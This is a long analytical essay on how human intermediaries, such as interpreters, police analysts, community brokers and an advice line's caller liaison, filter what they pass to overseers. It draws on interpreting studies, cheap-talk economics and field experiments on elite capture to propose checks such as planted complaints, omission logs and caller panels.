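The interpreter then goes on without waiting for the doctor. He asks whether the pain is related to stress, and the man says yes. He asks whether it is unrelated to physical work, and the man answers that he doesn't do any physical work and has even tried exercising. The man starts to explain something about restoring his normal breathing, but the interpreter interrupts to ask whether his heart hurts when he exercises or walks outside. The man says it sometimes does. The interpreter tells the doctor that the pain is sometimes related to stress and sometimes to exertion.

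That last report is accurate and contains what a busy doctor would want to know, but it omits that the man sees his lack of physical work as a problem and has been exercising to correct it. It also reduces his "circumstances of life" to "stress".

Bolden found that the interpreter's questions followed a doctor's usual checklist for chest pain: how often it comes, what it feels like, what sets it off and what has helped. The interpreter's summaries mostly left out everything else. When the second patient said that her pain was worse when the weather changed, the interpreter told the doctor only "Pretty much every day."

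Another omission in her consultation looks more serious. A doctor asked whether she knew about nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain. The interpreter answered for her, saying he was sure she did, and then asked her whether she took it. She said "he" hadn't prescribed it and that she needed it. The interpreter told the doctor that it helped her when she took it but gave her a headache. In the exchange Bolden prints, nobody tells the doctor that she said she had no prescription.

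The interpreter did pass on some subjective remarks, such as the man's feeling that his heart was about to stop. Two consultations with one interpreter can show how filtering works but are too few to show how common it is. Still, Bolden's worry seems right, because an interpreter with little medical training cannot reliably tell which remarks will matter to a diagnosis. The advice-line intermediary could unintentionally start filtering in the same way. If the overseers always ask whether a complaint is about wording or delay, the intermediary will start asking callers the same question, and the son's point that his mother was alone will fit neither answer.

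### The Dutch police and the crime map

Hospital interpreters work between two people, but the most detailed evidence on intermediaries between an AI system and the people in charge comes from the Dutch police. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, reports on 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019, at a police station in a large city. She spent 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people and held 33 formal interviews with them, their managers, patrol officers and data scientists. She published the study with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

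The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divides the country into small squares and predicts where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft are most likely in the coming week. It shows the predictions as coloured squares on a map. The data scientists who built it worked in a different building and rarely spoke to police managers. After a trial in 2015, evaluators recommended that "intelligence officers" explain the predictions to the managers. The officers were back-office staff who looked things up in police databases. Their job had low status and required no knowledge of technology or policing.

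At first the officers acted as *messengers*. Each week they clicked through 168 combinations of time and crime type and copied every prediction into a document, because they were afraid of leaving out one that might come true. The document listed an average of 28 times and 56 places. The managers found it too long and too vague to use, and the data scientists wanted the officers to add reasons and local detail.

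The officers then became *interpreters*, people who explain what something means. To do this, they needed to know why the system had coloured a particular square. One of them, Fred, said that if a prediction came from past burglaries, he could suggest patrols, but if it came from the wealth of the area, the police should tell residents to improve their locks. The data scientists gave the officers a list of the system's 47 variables but didn't tell them which ones were behind any given prediction.

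So the officers looked for reasons in the police records. They noticed, for instance, that someone who is burgled while at work reports a range of times, such as 8 am to 6 pm. They reasoned that CAS counted only the start of the range, which would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. The data scientists replied that their method was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer told them that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

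The officers had more success with the managers, who asked for "as little as possible". The officers cut the list to five times and two places. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglaries in an area with none the week before, and added details of the housing or the names of likely suspects. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though it may have had nothing to do with the fall. They also gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings.

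In the last stage the officers were *curators*, who chose what the managers would see. They had given up on understanding CAS. At their request, the local IT desk built an Excel tool that sorted and analysed past crime reports but made no predictions. The officers based their advice on this tool and sometimes checked their view against CAS. They presented the advice on a single slide, without sources. Their head of department wanted to keep the managers out of the choice of tools. The managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually followed the advice on the slide.

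The managers never noticed the change. *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, reports that police officers came to believe more strongly in the algorithm's objectivity, even though the advice they received was largely human judgement.

Waardenburg attributes the change mainly to the opacity of machine learning. The officers could not translate what they did not understand, so they replaced it with something they could explain. This is a convincing account of how they felt, but CAS was less opaque than the data scientists claimed. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. A programmer could list the variables that contributed most to a prediction, though the list would not prove what causes burglaries. One officer said that even a top three would help, but nobody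 built it. Since the managers didn't want reasons, even a clearer system might have fallen out of use.

The officers' advice may have been better than the system's predictions. The officers had spotted what looked like real faults in the system, and the study did not test which source prevented more crime. The filtering still did harm, because it left the managers unable to find out which was better. If burglaries had risen, the managers would have asked the data scientists to repair a system whose predictions they were no longer receiving.

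The comparison with the advice line is imperfect, because the police officers filtered a system's output, while the intermediary mostly filters what callers say about a system. But the overseers are in much the same position as the police managers. They want short reports, can't read the originals, and will probably stop asking where the advice comes from once it seems to work.

### Bias, haste or expertise

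Davidson reads filtering as loyalty to the institution. The same omissions could also reflect skill, or time pressure, since a hospital with a full waiting room needs somebody to cut the conversation short. In *Communication Skills of Medical Interpreters*, a study of how health professionals and interpreters see the job, the most skilled interpreters were those who intervened when necessary and took account of both sides. But doctors may not see an intervention as skillful. Some of the Belgian general practitioners in *Preferences and challenges regarding medical decision-making among patients with a migration background* complained of professional interpreters who took over the consultation, although they preferred professionals for complex or sensitive matters.

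These explanations predict different things, so the authority can test them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards the institution | Criticism of the overseers goes missing even in quiet weeks | Criticism gets through as often as other complaints of similar seriousness |
| Time pressure | All kinds of complaint get through more often when the intermediary has more hours | Extra hours make no difference |
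| Useful expertise | Callers and outside readers agree that the missing complaints were repeats or trivial | Callers say that what went missing was the main point |

More than one explanation can be true. Suppose the intermediary reports 60 per cent of ordinary complaints and 20 per cent of those that criticise the overseers. The authority then pays for an extra day a week, and the figures rise to 90 and 30 per cent. Time pressure was clearly part of the problem, but it can't explain why criticism is still reported only a third as often, because a shortage of time limits how many complaints the intermediary can report, not which ones.

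Expertise is harder to judge because it depends on whose standard the authority uses. Bolden's interpreter may have done quite well with the first patient by a cardiologist's standard, but by the patient's standard he missed what mattered. An intermediary who knows what the overseers consider important, and passes on only that, will hide the difference in values that the authority created the job to reveal. Callers as well as clinicians should judge the omissions, just as they should judge the errors.

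Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, show how to use real complaints to test rival explanations for filtering. They compared a Chinese monitoring agency's internal messages to higher officials with the grievances that citizens had posted publicly online. According to Stanford News (2018), complaints that accused city officials of misconduct, such as embezzlement or violence, were less likely to be passed up than complaints about pollution or education. Pan and Chen checked the records to see whether officials might have held these complaints back because they were unreliable, based on hearsay or too minor to matter, and concluded that officials were distorting what they reported. Most interpreters have less to hide than those officials did, but the method can still be applied to them because it doesn't depend on the motive for filtering.

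### Comparing complaints with reports

The advice line can copy this method because it keeps its written conversations. Someone other than the intermediary labels every complaint and every passage in the reports by subject, then compares the two sets of labels. A language model could do most of the labelling, and a person who knows the language could check a sample. The comparison has to allow for complaints that the intermediary has rightly combined, since reporting in one sentence that 40 callers objected to a rule is better than quoting all 40.

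A similar comparison would probably have exposed the change at the Dutch police station quickly. A manager would only have had to put a few weeks of slides beside the CAS map.

The weak point of this comparison is its list of subjects. If the list includes "tone" but not "who should hear first", the son's complaint will count as reported even if the overseers read only that some callers find the answers blunt. The callers' panel should therefore help write the list from a sample of raw complaints, before anyone looks at the reports. The comparison also leaves out whatever callers tell the intermediary by phone or in person, and those may be the complaints callers care about most.

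### Logging what was left out

The intermediary could also record a reason for each complaint left out of a report. Six reasons would cover most cases: repeat, unclear, private, outside the authority's control, no time, or other. At 30 seconds each, the 140 unquoted complaints in the opening example would take 70 minutes a month. For anything a caller said in confidence, the log should record only that something was held back.

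Overseers have to accept "no time" as an answer. If they treat it as an admission of laziness, the intermediary will write "unclear" instead, and the authority will lose its best evidence about workload.

A log records only the omissions that the intermediary notices. Bolden's interpreter might never have logged the remark about the weather, because he may not have thought of it as information. An intermediary who is deliberately protecting the overseers can also log an awkward complaint as a repeat. A second person should check the reasons given for 20 entries each month. If most of the complaints marked "repeat" don't match an earlier complaint, the authority has found selective filtering and has a rough idea of what the intermediary removes.

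### Planting known complaints

Neither of these checks controls what callers complain about, so a difference between subjects might reflect how serious or clear the complaints were. Planted complaints avoid this problem. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, used this approach in an online experiment across 2,103 Chinese counties to see what made local governments answer citizens' requests. About a third answered without any added pressure. Other messages threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

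For the advice line, testers could write 20 pairs of complaints. The two complaints in each pair would be equally long, polite and serious, but one would be about something neutral, such as a clinic's opening hours, and the other would criticise a decision by the overseers. Suppose the intermediary reports 16 of the neutral complaints and nine of the critical ones. In eight pairs the intermediary reports only the neutral complaint, and in one pair only the critical one. If the intermediary had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. This result would justify further investigation, but not dismissing anyone.

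Planting fake complaints takes time from genuine callers, and in a small community the intermediary may soon suspect a complaint is fake because nobody has heard of the person who wrote it. The authority should say in advance that it runs such tests, never plant an emergency, and remove the fakes before the overseers act on them. The tests can detect only the kinds of filtering that testers think to look for. For example, testers who didn't know that families care about who hears news first would not write a complaint about it.

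### Asking the people who complained

Callers already get the chance to correct what a report says about them. If someone had read "once or twice a week maybe" back to Bolden's first patient, he could have said again that it depended on his life. To find filtering, the authority also has to ask callers who are not in the report. An interviewer from outside the advice line could contact 20 of these callers each month, chosen at random, and ask what they had most wanted the overseers to know. Comparing their answers with the report would show whether it included their main points, perhaps in someone else's words.

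Most people think their own complaint deserved a mention, so a high overall rate of disappointment is weak evidence of filtering. A difference between complaint topics is stronger evidence. If nearly everyone who complained about appointments feels heard, but hardly anyone who complained about naming diseases does, the intermediary or the report format is probably filtering by topic. This check misses people who have stopped using the advice line, and some callers will not criticise an intermediary who lives nearby. Relatives may answer for the patient here too.

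The authority should check what the overseers asked for before it blames the intermediary. The Dutch officers passed on everything at first, then learned from their managers to pass on almost nothing. If the overseers will read only one page, the intermediary can still attach a count of all 200 complaints by subject. The overseers would then see that 40 callers objected to their rule, even if the page quoted only four of them.

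## Using one intermediary or several

An authority that suspects its intermediary of filtering may want to hire a second one and compare their reports. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually with a politician or manager in place of the overseers and an expert in place of the intermediary. They use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. An intermediary's claim that callers feel "very strongly" about a rule, based on private phone calls, is close to cheap talk. Quotations in the intermediary's reports are not, because the authority can compare most of them with stored conversations.

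### What overseers can learn from one biased intermediary

In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an adviser knows a fact that the decision maker doesn't. Both want the response to depend on the fact, but the adviser always prefers a somewhat stronger response, and both know this. If the decision maker believed precise reports, the adviser would exaggerate. The decision maker would then discount the reports, and the adviser would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can credibly report only which of a few ranges the fact lies in. The adviser reports the range truthfully because claiming the next one up would bring a response too strong even for the adviser.

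Suppose the seriousness of a harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overseers want a response that matches it, and the intermediary wants one that is higher by *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. At the boundary between two ranges, the intermediary must be indifferent between the two responses, or they would misreport harms near the boundary. It follows, as Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) for a course at MIT shows, that each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *L*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when

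*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *L* has to be positive, *N* different reports are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

With *b* = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two reports and 1.2 for three, so the intermediary can credibly say only "minor" or "serious". "Minor" covers harms from 0 to (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and "serious" covers the rest. The overseers respond with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An intermediary who sees a harm of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully reports "minor". At a harm of 0.3, they want a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

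The overseers' expected squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If they learned nothing and always responded with 0.5, it would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Difference in aims (*b*) | Most reports possible | Dividing points | Overseers' expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

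These are the best cases. If overseers ignore every report, the intermediary has no reason to make reports informative, so even a small difference in aims can end with nobody learning anything. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.

*Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises earlier laboratory experiments in which listeners learned less when their aims differed more from their advisers', but advisers told the truth more often, and listeners believed them more readily, than the theory predicts. An intermediary with a three-year contract and a reputation to protect may also be more honest than someone who reports only once.

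The model takes the overseers' wishes as the standard and counts the intermediary's departure from them as bias, *b*. But if the intermediary wants a stronger response because callers do, *b* is the gap between the callers' values and the overseers'. With *b* = 0.1, the callers' expected loss is 0.031 + 0.1², or 0.041. Perfectly believable reports would reduce it only to 0.01, because the overseers would still choose a response 0.1 below what callers want. Better communication therefore helps both sides but doesn't resolve their disagreement over values.

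If the overseers let the intermediary choose the response, their error would also be about 0.01, much lower than 0.031. However, the role description rules this out for medical advice and disputes about values, and the calculation assumes that the intermediary is never wrong about the harm. The result still suggests letting the intermediary make small choices that the overseers can easily reverse, such as which of two approved phrases to use for a week.

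The authority could estimate *b* by describing 20 cases in full to the overseers and the intermediary and asking each how strong the response should be. Since they all have the same facts, any difference in their answers reflects their aims. If the difference is small, a second intermediary would have little bias to correct.

### Longer chains and mediators

The intermediary may also be in the middle of a chain. For example, a caller may tell the intermediary how badly an answer affected her, and the intermediary may tell a manager, who summarises it for the overseers. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, assume that everyone in the chain has their own aims and wants to influence the final decision. If nobody chooses messages at random, adding people to the chain cannot improve the information that reaches the end, and their order makes no difference. Their *Supplementary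 appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that making any link more biased can only reduce the set of possible outcomes. A loyal manager therefore cannot restore detail that a biased intermediary has obscured.

Ambrus and colleagues also show that none of these results holds once people choose some messages at random. Suppose callers want a response 0.3 higher than the overseers do, so direct talk conveys nothing. A neutral mediator asks each caller whether the harm is above 0.1 ("serious") or below it ("minor"). The mediator passes on every "minor" report unchanged but randomly changes two in 27 "serious" reports to "minor".

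Because some serious harms now reach the overseers as "minor", they respond to "minor" with 0.25 instead of 0.05. They respond to "serious" with 0.55. A caller with a harm of exactly 0.1 wants 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so callers with smaller harms prefer 0.25 and no longer have a reason to exaggerate. The overseers' expected squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.071. Ivanov's *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (2014) gives a general condition under which a mediator helps, including in some cases where direct talk conveys nothing.

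The mediator may not need to be neutral. According to Ivanov's *Communication via a strategic mediator* (2010), however much the expert's aims differ from the decision maker's, some mediator with aims of their own serves the decision maker as well as the best neutral one. This is a reason not to reject every candidate who has an agenda. But the paper proves only that such a mediator exists, and an authority would struggle to measure a candidate's agenda precisely enough to know it had found one. The authority also could not defend deliberately mislabelling 7 per cent of serious harms.

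### Two intermediaries who want different things

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan study a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. Both experts know the truth, and everyone knows their biases. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the second case, a longer debate with a chance to reply can reveal the whole truth.

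On the advice line, two intermediaries who both want risks softened would therefore add little to each other's reports. A report that softening has led callers to miss appointments is more convincing from someone who favours softening than from someone who opposes it. So the overseers could choose one person who works with families and another who campaigns for patients' right to know.

Dividing the topics among several intermediaries may work even better. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a decision maker facing two issues can sometimes learn the full truth from two biased experts. In the simplest case, each expert shares the decision maker's aims on one issue, and the decision maker follows each expert only on that issue.

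Vespa and Wilson tested this in a laboratory, where the decision maker had to find one correct point among 129,600. In the simplest case, just under a quarter of the choices were exactly right and many others were close. The experimenters then changed the experts' biases so that the decision maker had to combine both experts' advice across both issues. The decision maker could still work out the full truth in theory, but people treated each issue separately and did much worse. Most experts exaggerated in their own favour. Overseers who hire two intermediaries should therefore give each a clear topic, such as wording for one and privacy from relatives for the other, rather than expect to work out the truth from two sets of exaggerations.

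### Paying an advocate for each side

The advisers discussed so far already know the facts, but the agents in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) have to find them. Beniers, Dur and Swank set out the assumptions in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003). The employer cannot verify how much effort agents put into searching, and agents can neither forge nor hide what they find. The employer can tie pay to the final decision but not to the quality of the evidence.

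Suppose the overseers could make the advice line's wording softer, make it plainer or leave it alone. A week's search for evidence in favour of either change has a 50 per cent chance of finding some. If evidence turns up for both changes, it cancels out and the wording stays as it is.

A single intermediary who earns a bonus for any change has no reason to search for evidence on both sides, however large the bonus. Searching for one kind of evidence leads to a change half the time. So does searching for both, because a change then requires exactly one search to succeed, and the second week of work therefore doesn't raise the chance of a bonus.

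With two advocates, one earns a bonus if the wording becomes softer and the other if it becomes plainer. Each earns it only if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. If each values a week's effort at $1,000, a bonus of $4,000 is just enough to make searching worthwhile, and the authority expects to pay $2,000 in total.

Beniers and colleagues found that a longer search can lead one advocate to give up. If the advocate for softer wording finds evidence in the first week, the other stops searching, because they can at best keep the wording as it is, which earns no bonus. One solution is to let the advocates take turns and set the second one's bonus after the first has reported. This costs less than paying both to keep going, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

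Bonuses for decisions would break the authority's rule of fixed pay. That rule is sound, because an advocate paid by decision could leave out a caller who disagreed. The authority could instead recruit people who already care about one side and pay them a flat fee. *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's work, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Both advocates should have access to the same stored conversations, with names removed, so that each can point out what the other left out.

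### Honest mistakes and divided communities

The advice changes if the intermediaries are honest but sometimes wrong. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert on the same side adds nothing because the first already knows the truth. Suppose two honest intermediaries each estimate the seriousness of a harm with an expected squared error of 0.04. If their mistakes are independent, averaging the two estimates halves the error to 0.02. If both talk mainly to the same older callers and make the same mistakes, the error stays at 0.04. A second honest intermediary should therefore know different callers from the first, whatever opinions that intermediary holds.

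Treating honest mistakes as lies would be worse than ignoring them. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which the decision maker asks two experts the same question and, if they disagree, takes an action that both dislike. This gives experts who know the truth a strong incentive to report it. But suppose two honest intermediaries each judge 85 per cent of complaints correctly as serious or minor, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree about 26 per cent of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), and callers would suffer from the action meant to deter lying. The same problem would arise if the decision maker punished disagreements between the intermediary and a check interpreter.

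A more basic assumption, that there is one right level of response, fails when the community is divided. Suppose half the callers want a response of 0.2 and half want 0.8. A perfectly honest report of the average leads the overseers to choose 0.5, which is 0.3 away from what every caller wants. Each caller's squared error is then 0.09, and no single response gives a lower average squared error. Letting each caller choose can reduce this error in a way that better reporting cannot.

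A panel's usefulness also depends on how knowledge is divided among its members. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl compare one adviser who knows everything with several who each know a different but related piece. In their model, the separate advisers tell a single listener nothing useful, though they can reveal everything to several listeners. Real panel members may be much more forthcoming, but the result is a reason for caution in assuming that nine people who each know part of a community will be as informative as one person who knows all of it.

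### ASHABot: many supervisors, one answer

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot in India that combined several people's answers. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used a library of approved documents to answer questions from health workers called ASHAs. Twenty ASHAs in Rajasthan used it between May and August 2024. When it could not find an answer, it sent the question to the 15 nurse-midwives taking part, who belong to the group that supervises ASHAs.

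The chatbot needed at least three relevant replies. It took the most common answer, used a majority vote if the replies conflicted, and asked more nurse-midwives if there was a tie. It then sent the ASHA one combined answer without naming anyone. Doctors on the research team approved any additions to the library.

Supervisors could not see the ASHAs' conversations, which encouraged some of them to admit mistakes. One had given two babies each other's vaccines during a chaotic session and asked the chatbot what to do, a question she said she would not have taken to a nurse-midwife or doctor. But another ASHA, who wanted to ask about domestic violence, was afraid that someone would trace the question to her and that the woman's family would suffer. Some thought that the organisation running the chatbot was watching, or that a person was writing its answers.

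The consensus system worked badly. Only 19 of the 264 questions that the chatbot passed on (about 7 per cent) reached a consensus. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives were busy and unpaid for the extra work. Many ignored questions rather than admit on record that they did not know, and one feared that "everyone will know". A few felt that combining the answers reduced their personal responsibility. They also wanted to see one another's replies, which the chatbot did not show them.

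Some questions had no single answer. One ASHA asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, and a nurse-midwife did not reply because the answer depended on the pregnancy and she could not ask for details. Another ASHA asked whether there should be child marriage. A majority vote can give a usable answer about a vaccine schedule, but on a question like child marriage the result mainly depends on which nurse-midwives happen to reply.

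### What a majority vote does to a minority

Majority voting discards minority answers, which makes it good at settling facts but bad at reporting values. If each panel member independently has a 70 per cent chance of getting a factual question right, the majority on a panel of three will be right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority on a panel of nine will be right 90 per cent of the time.

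Suppose that 70 per cent of callers accept an answer and 30 per cent object to it. If the authority picks three callers at random and reports only the majority view, it will report "acceptable" 78 per cent of the time. With nine callers, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. The authority is therefore less likely to report an objection with the larger panel, even though the chance that the panel includes at least one objector rises from 66 to 96 per cent. The authority loses these objectors' views only when it reduces the panel's answers to a single verdict.

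Discussion until everyone agrees could hide even more, because a daughter-in-law may give way to an older relative before anyone counts. The advice line could use these rules for a panel:

1. Members write their answers separately before they discuss them, and "I don't know" counts as an answer.
2. On a question of fact, the panel reports the majority answer and the number who disagreed. A clinician checks anything medical.
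3. On a question of values, the panel reports how many members chose each option and the main reasons on every side. It does not have to agree.
4. Any member may add an unsigned objection in their own words. If the wording would identify them, they decide whether to send it.
5. The report goes out after five working days with whatever answers have arrived.

When one rule has to apply to all callers, the panel still has to choose it, and some people won't get the rule they want. But if overseers know that three of nine members objected, they can look for an exception that would help those people.

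### One reporter, two or a panel

The costs below assume that a full-time intermediary works 150 hours a month and that each of nine panel members gives four hours.

| Arrangement | When it works best | Main weakness | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral reporter | The reporter's aims are close to neutral, and the authority can check most claims | Nobody challenges the reporter's blind spots | 150 hours |
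| Two opposed reporters | The overseers face a disputed rule and evidence that is hard to check | People who want neither side's outcome may go unheard | 300 hours, and twice as many reports for the overseers to read |
| A panel of callers | One rule has to apply to people who want different things | It depends on whoever prepares its questions | 36 hours, plus about 10 to prepare cases |

The panel looks cheap because its members do not phone callers or read conversations, so it cannot replace a reporter. Most authorities should start with one reporter and bring in the panel when a dispute over values needs a decision. In the son's case, the reporter would supply the complaints and the callers' own answers, and the panel would show how many members want the system to ask before it names a serious disease.

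Opposed advocates are worth hiring for a few weeks when the overseers are about to change an important rule. Two advocates working 30 hours each would add 60 hours. A permanent second reporter is harder to justify, because the first reporter's team could use the same 150 hours a month to hold 300 half-hour conversations with callers who had not complained.

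## Limiting private gain and keeping a direct channel open

An authority that relies on one reporter saves money, but that reporter becomes the only link between callers and overseers. Callers need this intermediary to get a correction, and overseers need them to learn what callers think. This gives the intermediary power, whatever their salary or contract. *Capture* is the use of that power to benefit the intermediary, their associates or a local elite. The main remedy is a *direct channel*, which lets callers reach the overseers without going through the intermediary.

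### How brokers profit from the gap

In *Aspects of Group Relations in a Complex Society* (1956), the anthropologist Eric Wolf described the people who connected Mexican villages to national institutions. They had to serve both sides and cope with the conflicts between them. But Wolf noted that they could not settle those conflicts for good, because then nobody would need a go-between. Clifford Geertz described a more fragile kind of broker in *The Javanese Kijaji* (1960). The kijaji were Muslim teachers who linked Javanese peasants to the wider Islamic world, and after independence many of them also linked peasants to national politics. Villagers followed the kijaji for their religious standing, which the teachers risked losing if they became too much like politicians.

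Wolf's point applies even to an honest intermediary, who may be slow to suggest a change that would reduce their own work. If the advice line starts asking callers how they want to hear about serious risks, for example, complaints like the son's will mostly stop, and the intermediary will have less to do.

In *Brokerage* (2012), a review of later research, Katherine Stovel and Lynette Shaw concluded that a broker's position can help people trade and cooperate, but can also lead to exploitation and corruption. Outsiders often can't tell which is happening, because helpful and self-serving brokers both do favours for people.

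Colonial officials in French West Africa depended on African interpreters because few of them spoke the local languages. In "Circle of Iron" (2003), a study of cases from the 1890s and early 1900s, the historian Emily Osborn found that interpreters, clerks and guards often controlled what information passed between the French and the people they ruled. The Malian writer Amadou Hampâté Bâ recorded one interpreter's life in *The Fortunes of Wangrin* (1973), based on what the man had told him. During the First World War, Wangrin made money from cattle he requisitioned in the name of the French army. Herders who doubted an order would have had to question the French through an interpreter. The book reads like a novel and Wangrin may have embellished his exploits, but Bâ insisted that the story was true.

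### A lottery between two candidates in Uganda

Favouritism is hard to prove because a broker's friends may do well simply by being richer or keener than other people. *Social Incentives, Delivery Agents, and the Effectiveness of Development Interventions* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in south-western Uganda that used a lottery to get round this problem. The charity BRAC recruited local women to sell improved seeds below the market price and teach farming techniques. BRAC told these agents that the programme was meant for the poorest farmers. It paid them a small commission, worth about 3 per cent of their yearly consumption if they met their target, and could not easily observe how they chose whom to help.

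In each of 60 communities, BRAC shortlisted two women. The researchers asked farmers whether each woman was a friend, a relative or someone they talked to about farming, and then chose one of the two as the agent by lot. About 10 per cent of farmers had ties only to the winner and 15 per cent only to the loser. These two groups were similar before the lottery, so a later difference in who got help should come from knowing the agent.

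The agents served 1.9 per cent of the farmers who knew only the losing candidate. Farmers who knew only the agent were 6.2 percentage points more likely to get seeds or training. Nearly all of this advantage went to better-off farmers.

| Farmer's household | Share served if they knew only the losing candidate | Share served if they knew only the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter, by spending on food | 3.6% | 4.5% |
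| Everyone else | 1.4% | 9.1% |

The agents did not favour people of their own religion or ethnic group, but they did favour farmers who knew only them over farmers who knew both candidates. This preference is hard to explain if they were just helping whoever they found easiest to talk to. Bandiera and colleagues also found no sign that better-off farmers earned more from the seeds than poor ones, or shared the proceeds with poorer neighbours.

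The researchers suspected that better-off contacts were rewarding the agents in return for their help. They did not observe any payments, so they borrowed a method for detecting tax evasion and looked at what the agents owned. They used the records of similar women in villages without the programme to predict how much each agent's assets should have grown. Agents with a larger number of better-off contacts exceeded the prediction by more. Bandiera and colleagues estimated the private gain at about 244,000 shillings ($97), seven times the $13 that the programme added to an average farmer's profits for the season.

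That multiple is much less certain than the favouritism. Across all 60 agents, assets grew about as much as predicted, so the estimate depends on comparing agents who had many better-off contacts with those who had few. The average farmer's gain also includes the many farmers who got no seeds, so a farmer who did get them probably gained well over $13. Agents could also use the seeds on their own land, though the researchers doubt this explains most of the difference.

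The agents' contacts were also useful. An agent served about one more farmer for every seven additional contacts, and profits in the programme villages rose by 44 per cent on average, from a very low base. An authority that hired only people with no friends in the community would avoid some favouritism but lose much of the reason for having an intermediary.

### Where leaders took less

Other experiments found less capture, or found it only among some leaders. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) studied an Indonesian programme that gave poor households about $150 a year for up to six years in *Does Elite Capture Matter?* According to J-PAL's *Local Elites and Targeted Social Programs in Indonesia*, the government used a survey of household assets to choose recipients in 200 villages, an open community meeting made the final choice in another 100, and a closed meeting of five to eight local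 leaders made it in a further 100. Leaders and their relatives were no more likely to receive the money than other households with similar spending, even where the leaders decided in closed meetings.

In older programmes, formal leaders, such as village heads, and their relatives were 8 percentage points more likely than comparable households to get subsidised health insurance. In almost every one of these programmes, informal leaders, whose influence came from their neighbours' respect, were less likely than comparable households to benefit. Officials favoured formal leaders and their relatives when they handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the lists. This favouritism was, if anything, more common where villagers elected their head.

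The harm was small because formal leaders and their relatives made up at most 15 per cent of the population and were only about 9 per cent richer than their neighbours. If 15 households in 100 are 8 percentage points more likely to get insurance, about one extra household benefits, out of 43 covered. Alatas and colleagues estimated that ending capture would raise the programmes' benefit to society by less than 1 per cent, while applying the asset test properly would raise it by as much as 26 to 31 per cent.

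*Chief for a Day*, by Voors, Turley and colleagues, directly compared leaders with ordinary villagers in Sierra Leone. A conservation programme gave 56 villages near the Gola Rainforest grants worth $437 on average, and most villages chose to build something, such as a latrine or a mosque. The researchers then decided at random who would manage the work. In some villages the chief managed it with the women's and youth leaders, and in others three heads of household chosen by lot did. Engineers later valued each project and looked for missing materials, without knowing in advance who had managed it.

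Voors and colleagues found little evidence that the leaders diverted more than the ordinary villagers, though with so few villages the estimate is imprecise. The leaders started 77 per cent of their projects and finished about 53 per cent. The villagers' rates were 23 to 30 percentage points lower, and they did especially badly where the chief had few potential rivals. Powerful chiefs may have sabotaged the villagers' projects so that the charity would work through the chief next time, but the researchers call this speculative. The charity also delivered the first materials late to 58 per cent of the villagers' committees, compared with 23 per cent of the leaders'.

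In *Incentives, Administrative Capture and Preference Aggregation in Community-Based Targeting*, Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results from an experiment in 180 Ethiopian villages. They asked six leaders in each village to divide a sum among 20 households. The leaders could first keep up to 10 per cent for "administrative costs", although the researchers had already paid them for their time. On average, they kept 9.6 per cent of a real budget of 20,000 birr (about $360), compared with 6.5 per cent of an imaginary budget of the same size. With the real budget, 93 per cent of the groups kept the full 10 per cent.

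Across all the villages, the leaders claimed an average of 1,457 birr. Abay and colleagues estimated that phoning the recipients would have cost about 95 birr and visiting them about 162. When leaders decided as a group, they took more than they had proposed individually. Some leaders may have seen the money as a fair fee. In Sierra Leone, 71 per cent of villagers said a chief should take some of a project's resources for himself. Because of the 10 per cent limit, the experiment cannot show how much the Ethiopian leaders would have taken without it.

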